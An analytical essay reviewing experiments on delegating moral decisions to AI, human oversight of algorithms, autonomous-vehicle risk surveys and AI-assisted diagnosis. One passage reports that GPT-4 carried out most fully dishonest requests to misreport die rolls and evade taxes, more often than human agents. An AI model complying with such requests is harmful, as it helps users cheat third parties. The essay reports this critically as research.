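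Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate to shed responsibility. In the second experiment, which Hüholt also reports in her dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), participants rated their responsibility on a five-point scale. Those who could have used an AI but decided themselves averaged 4.13, and those who delegated to it averaged 3.13. With a human delegate, the averages were 3.97 and 3.21. But participants chose whether to delegate, and people who already feel little responsibility may be the ones who do. Hüholt concedes that the direction of causation is unclear. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) found that people dividing ten dollars were more likely to involve an AI if they attributed more responsibility to it, but the direction of causation is unclear there too.

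Kirchkamp and Strobel avoided this problem by assigning the partner themselves. In their game, two decision-makers could take 12 euros each and leave a third person 2, or all three could receive 10. The unequal split went through only if both decision-makers chose it. For some participants the second decision-maker was a person, and for others it was a computer that chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions. Participants felt about as responsible and as guilty with a computer as with a person. However, they could not hand the decision over completely.

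Better evidence for Hüholt and Szech's view comes from a part of their second experiment that they did randomize. Some participants knew that the donation might really go ahead, and others knew that it was hypothetical. Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 26 to 30 percent and lowered delegation to a human from 21 to 16 percent. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, real stakes also raised the average rating of an AI's ability to make such decisions from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to a human, the rating of AI stayed at 2.47. Hüholt and Szech infer that people convince themselves of the AI's ability when they need an excuse.

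The change in the ratings is small, and the reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit the theory less well. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 percent said it would decide better, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among the 27 people who delegated to a human, 44 percent mentioned responsibility. Hüholt treats the belief that the AI would decide better as part of the self-justification, since participants knew almost nothing about the AI, but they may have sincerely believed it.

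### Cheating through a machine

In Feier's game and the donation experiments, delegators had no money to gain from a bad result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who did. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

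- When they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 percent were honest.
- When they chose a set of examples to train the machine, about 50 percent were.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent were.

A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to a moral reluctance to give an explicit order to cheat. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to say, even to herself, that the machine should lie. A dial with seven settings also offers many ways to be slightly dishonest, but the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reports instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

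When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than human agents. So they may have been attracted by the vagueness of the other instructions rather than by the machine. A manager can also tell an employee to improve the numbers without asking how. Participants could not use the dial or the training examples with a human agent, so the experiments don't show how much dishonesty a similarly vague order to a person would have produced.

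Human and machine agents differed more in whether they followed the instructions. According to a summary of the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents carried out 42 percent of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In a game about tax evasion, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls reduced compliance most, particularly when the researchers added this to the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

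### Letting the machine correct the human

Unlike a person who gives a machine a dishonest order, an overseer is supposed to stop a bad decision that somebody else has started. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel and colleagues used online experiments based on the power-to-take game to test whether overseers do this. Player A has ten units of money. Player B receives whatever part of it she requests, and A keeps the rest.

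The researchers then added a second request, made by an algorithm. B receives the smaller of the two requests, and A keeps the rest of the 10 units. Suppose B requests 7 without knowing the algorithm's request, which is 4. B receives 4 and A keeps 6, so the algorithm has corrected B. In the reverse arrangement, B sees the algorithm's request before making her own. Suppose the algorithm's request is 8. If B requests 5, both players end up with 5, and B has corrected the algorithm by giving up 3 units. If she requests 8 or more, she receives 8 and A keeps 2.

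When the algorithm was the corrective, B requested about as much as when another person was and, according to the slides of Ostermaier and colleagues, about as much as when she decided alone. But when B was the corrective and knew that the algorithm's request would not hold her back, she requested more than she would have alone. The article concludes that people take advantage of a machine's bad decisions and become its "partners in crime", so it favors having the machine correct the human.

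In both arrangements the lower request always applies, so neither side has the last word. They differ in whether B knows the algorithm's request before she makes her own. The results may therefore bear less on who should correct whom than on what the human should see first. An overseer who had to commit to a decision before seeing the machine's proposal would be in the same position as the B who did not know whether the algorithm would restrain her. That B was no greedier than a person deciding alone.

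The rule also limits the experiment as evidence against human oversight. B can lower the amount taken from A but cannot raise it above the algorithm's request, so A cannot do worse with an overseer than with the algorithm alone. A does do worse than with a human deciding without an algorithm, because a greedy algorithm leads B to ask for more.

B also earns money by failing to correct the algorithm. This is a reasonable model of a bank employee who reviews loan decisions and receives a commission on each loan, or of a landlord who checks the rents that a program suggests. It does not fit a caseworker on a fixed salary who reviews a program's refusals of benefits well, because she may overlook errors when she is tired or trusts the program, but she does not profit from them. For the bank and the landlord, the obvious remedy is an overseer with nothing to gain. B received the money in all the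 published comparisons, so they do not show whether a disinterested person would have corrected the algorithm.

People do not always give in to temptation. In Köbis's die-roll task, human agents did not fully comply with more than half of the dishonest requests, even though refusing could cost them a bonus. Those agents would have had to lie, whereas Player B only had to go along with a request that the algorithm had already made, and she may have felt that the algorithm had set the standard.

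The case for a machine corrective is plausible, though limited. If people do not become greedier when a machine may restrain them, a machine that makes modest requests will protect A. Kirchkamp and Strobel's game gives this some support, because there too either partner could enforce the fair split, and people chose about as selfishly with a computer as with a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) points out that machines already check people's conduct in tax enforcement, financial regulation and online labor platforms, but that researchers have hardly studied how people behave when a machine verifies what they report.

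But the protection depends entirely on *y*, and somebody has to choose its value. With *y* set to 9, the algorithm corrects almost nobody. In the experiment the researchers chose the value, and they had no interest in the money. In a firm it would often be chosen by the people whose decisions the machine is supposed to correct, or by their employer, and Köbis's results suggest that they would be tempted to choose a value that favors profit.

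## Surveys of the public and studies of medical experts

Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, cite a survey in which 73 percent of Germans rejected algorithms making decisions without a human check. Ethicists often object that machine learning is opaque, because nobody can contest a decision whose grounds are unknown. The researchers suspected that lay people also object that a machine cannot set a rule aside when a particular case seems to call for it.

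### Rules and discretion

They tested this in early 2020 with students at a technical university. Pairs of "workers" spent eight minutes moving on-screen sliders to their midpoints and earned ten cents for each correct one. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair and pooled the pair's money. People can disagree about how to divide such a pool fairly, since one worker may have done more and the other may have been luckier. Other participants, the "deciders", each proposed one of six rules, such as equal shares or pay by output, and the computer drew one of the proposals. Before starting work, and without knowing the rule, workers could pay ten cents to choose who would apply it.

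The algorithm always applied the rule as drawn. In the first experiment, the human decider could replace it at no cost after seeing what each worker had earned. In the second, a decider who replaced it lost the whole fee of ten euros.

| Human decider | Workers | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change the rule | 60 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Loses the fee for changing it | 58 | 14% | 19% | 67% |

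Jauernig and colleagues conclude that people value human discretion rather than dislike algorithms as such. This conflicts with the aversion "per se" that Gogoll and Uhl suspected in 2018. According to WCGE's *Responsibility and Retribution, or Why We Mistrust Algorithms*, Uhl once hypothesized in a talk that people dislike algorithms because handing them responsibility gets in the way of retribution. The conclusion also counts against this hypothesis, since workers who wanted somebody to blame should have paid for a human even when he was bound to the rule. But the test is not decisive, because a decider who would lose all his pay by departing from the rule is a poor target for blame. Also, only 19 workers in the second experiment chose either side, so a modest preference for the human could have gone unnoticed.

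The experiments are less informative about opacity. Workers knew that the algorithm would apply the rule mechanically, so the results show that people can object to an algorithm that has no hidden bias of its own. They do not show whether this objection is stronger than the objection to opacity, and Jauernig and colleagues acknowledge that transparency may still matter to people.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray had offered a different explanation in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). They found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. The belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel statistically accounted for part of the aversion. Such an analysis cannot establish whether the belief or the aversion came first, since people may deny that a robot judge has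 a mind because they dislike the idea of one. In three further studies, Bigman and Gray tried to make machines more acceptable, for example by limiting them to advice. Some changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

The workers did not prefer the human when he was bound to the rule, as they should have if people simply want a decider with a mind. Bigman and Gray could reply that a mind is of little use if it cannot affect the decision, and that people want a decider who is free to act on what he thinks and feels. *Ruled by robots* (2024), a study of redistribution, cites earlier findings that people judge algorithms less fair in "human tasks" because algorithms seem to lack intuition and subjective judgment. These findings fit both explanations. To separate them, the researchers would have had to offer the workers a machine that was allowed to depart from the rule. If people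 value discretion itself, such a machine should be about as popular as a human with the same freedom.

The deciders made little use of the freedom that workers valued. Only four of the 20 who could change the rule for free did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed. This looks more like insistence on their own principle than mercy toward a particular worker. People may therefore want a human in the loop because they hope for leniency, which the human seldom shows. They also seem to want that human to have real power. An official who risks her pay whenever she departs from the machine's recommendation would probably have appealed to these workers no more than the machine alone.

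### Distributing risk on the road

Krügel and Uhl have also asked the public what rules a machine should follow, mostly in surveys about self-driving cars. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), a dissertation that Uhl supervised, describes the research they started from. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather buy cars that always protect their passengers. The researchers called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 collected almost 40 million judgments from around the world on whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Overall, people preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of the preferences for humans and for the young differed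 between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries.

Critics object that real cars seldom choose between certain deaths, but shift small risks from one road user to another whenever they change their position in a lane. Krügel and Uhl first examined whether risk changes people's judgments. When a trolley was certain to kill five people, 92 percent of their American participants would have diverted it toward one person. When the five had an 80 percent chance of escaping, 49 percent would still have diverted it. The expected number of deaths is then one either way (0.2 × 5 = 1), so an even split makes sense. But the share who would divert the trolley fell gradually as the chances of the five improved, whereas people who strictly counted expected deaths would have had no reason to change their answer before this point.

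A survey of 1,807 Germans replaced the trolley problem with ordinary traffic. Participants saw a yellow self-driving car between two other vehicles and moved it to where they thought it should drive. The middle position minimized the probability of a collision, and any collision would kill everybody involved. For example, if the left car holds five people and the right car holds one, the risk of hitting each from the middle might be 10 in a million. Driving a little further to the right might change the risk to 6 in a million for the left car and 18 in a million for the right. The total risk of a collision would rise from 20 to 24 in a million, but expected deaths in the other cars would fall from 60 to 48 per million encounters (6 × 5 + 18 × 1 = 48).

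On average, participants moved the yellow car toward the vehicle with fewer people in it. They did so just as much when they imagined themselves as its passengers, although leaving the middle increased their own risk.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimizing the probability, and how they did so hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma did not appear in any of the countries. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would explain, whereas those in the German survey had given them slightly more.

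This consensus may partly reflect the choice of question. Krügel and Uhl mainly varied the number of lives, and the Moral Machine experiment had found a strong worldwide preference for saving more lives. Groups of countries in that experiment differed over age and animals, so the old disagreements might have returned if Krügel and Uhl had asked how much extra room a car should give a child. The disappearance of the social dilemma is also less surprising than it seems, because the conflict in 2016 was mainly between what people thought right and what they would buy. Moving the yellow car shows only what people think right, and they don't have to give anything up to be generous in a survey.

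Philosophers whom Krügel cites doubt that even real agreement would settle much. They argue that preferences can be racist and come without reasons, and that most respondents have no experience with self-driving cars. Krügel's own American survey of 1,138 people gives the last point some support. Most respondents believed that such cars would be able to stop and call the police after a collision, although the technology often cannot reliably detect one.

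In defense, Krügel argues that somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and that being able to measure a risk does not qualify engineers to decide whether others should bear it. This is a good reason to ask the public. Agreement across countries would also make a common standard easier to adopt, and would counter the complaint that manufacturers impose rules that people reject. But it would not show that the standard is fair to the people it disadvantages. Someone who usually drives alone would routinely get less room than a full car, and the average answer of other people does not mean that she has consented to this.

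### Responsibility for a diagnosis

In medicine, AI usually advises and a doctor decides, partly so that someone can be held responsible for mistakes. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, examined how the public assigns responsibility then. Each of 1,653 Germans read one of 16 versions of a case in which a doctor checks an image of a patient's breast for a tumor. An AI or a colleague gives right or wrong advice, and the doctor follows or overrules it. Participants rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved from 0 to 6. The table shows averages over all versions.

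| Party | Colleague as advisor | AI as advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Advisor | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |

When the doctor followed wrong advice, participants rated the AI's responsibility at 2.72 points and its developers' at 3.56, compared with 4.66 for a colleague who had made the same mistake. Participants who thought machines might become conscious held the AI more responsible. Whether the doctor missed a tumor or diagnosed one that was not there made almost no difference.

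The researchers added up the responsibility scores of all the humans after a wrong diagnosis. The total was lower when the advisor was an AI (13.70) than when it was a colleague (15.77). They regard this as a possible responsibility gap and worry that people in the health system may tolerate mistakes more easily if humans receive less blame. However, the total includes one fewer human when the advisor is an AI. The doctor, the hospital and the developers all received more responsibility than their counterparts in the cases with a colleague. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could assign responsibility to the AI without assigning less to anyone else.

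This is mildly reassuring for human oversight, because the public does not excuse a doctor just because a machine misled her. Participants in Feier's game were more lenient toward people whose machine had failed, but those people had handed over the task completely, while the doctor still made the decision. The survey did not measure how responsible doctors feel, which presumably matters more for how carefully they check the machine's advice.

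### Pathologists with an AI assistant

Uhl and Krügel also worked on an experiment with specialists. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024), 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumor DNA for a molecular test. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half of the images and much less so on others.

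The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. An expert who first says 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent scores 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

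The main claim is that an AI that makes the same mistake as an expert may reinforce it through confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. For final estimates that were wrong, the researchers calculated how much weight the experts had given to the AI's estimate and to their own first estimate. When the two estimates had been close together and wrong in the same direction, the experts gave the AI's a weight of 0.60 and their own 0.25. When the estimates had been more than 15 points apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

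The selection of cases may explain part of this difference. The analysis left out correct answers, so it dropped cases in which the AI disagreed with an expert, was right, and the expert accepted its estimate. Accepting the AI's estimate never removed a case when the AI agreed with the expert, because the researchers kept only those cases in which it was wrong. The comparison therefore understates how readily experts followed an AI that contradicted them. It is also hard to tell which estimate an expert followed when the two were nearly the same.

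Contrary to the researchers' expectation, time pressure seemed to weaken the bias. For every point of initial disagreement, the final estimate stayed 0.65 points away from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues concede that experts who gave the AI's estimate a fixed weight could produce such a pattern. An expert who always moved 35 percent of the way toward the AI, regardless of whether they agreed, would also produce a figure of 0.65. The drop to 0.56 may just be another measure of the greater reliance on the AI under time pressure.

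The danger they describe is real even if these statistics exaggerate it. They cite a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors, because an overseer cannot catch a machine's mistakes if she would make the same ones.

### Experts and lay users

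Uhl has summed up his research by saying that experts are often too skeptical of AI and lay users often too trusting, according to *Studie Vertrauen & KI*, a May 2026 press release from Gesundheitsindustrie BW. He thinks medical staff tend to overestimate themselves, and that the more people consider themselves superior to an AI, the more they ignore its recommendations.

The pathologists do not fit this description well. They gave the AI about as much weight as their own first estimates. Their average reliance does not show whether that was too little, because that depends on how accurate they were compared with the AI. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues review had mixed results. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more skeptical of an AI that contradicted them, as Uhl would expect. But experts who used AI to identify dividing cells failed to reject many false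 labels that researchers had planted.

The evidence on lay users comes mostly from the experiments on moral advice, in which ChatGPT swayed people who believed they would have reached the same judgment alone. Researchers can test whether doctors rely on an AI more when it is right, because a biopsy or the later course of an illness can prove a diagnosis wrong. Moral advice has no such test, so it is harder to say whether people trusted ChatGPT too much. On almost any moral view, it seems a fault to be swayed by whichever of two opposite recommendations one happens to see, but human advisors swayed participants too, so this is only weak evidence of excessive trust in AI.

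None of these studies gave experts and lay users the same task, so Uhl's contrast mixes a difference between people with a difference between tasks. His current project may help separate the two. Krügel points out in the press release that doctors are not the only people who overestimate themselves, so the team is testing the general public on pictures of cats. Participants sort the pictures into domestic cats, wildcats and big cats with an AI's help, and most disagreements arise over borderline cases, such as a large domestic cat that resembles a wildcat. If lay people ignore good advice in this task, feeling competent may matter more than being an expert.

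The team is trying two ways to reduce skepticism: coloring the parts of an image that determined the AI's answer and stating how certain the AI is. Both increase trust, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW. But an overseer needs to trust the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Accurate statements of certainty could help because they vary from case to case. Colored images may make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

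For moral questions, Uhl proposes chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers. In an American experiment, his group had Republicans and Democrats talk to a chatbot and then redistribute tax money. Those who talked to an ordinary chatbot tended to favor members of their own party, while those who talked to a questioning one mostly did not. Researchers can count favoritism, so the experiment partly gets around the lack of a standard. But since both groups talked to a chatbot, the questioning one may have reduced favoritism or the ordinary one may have increased it.
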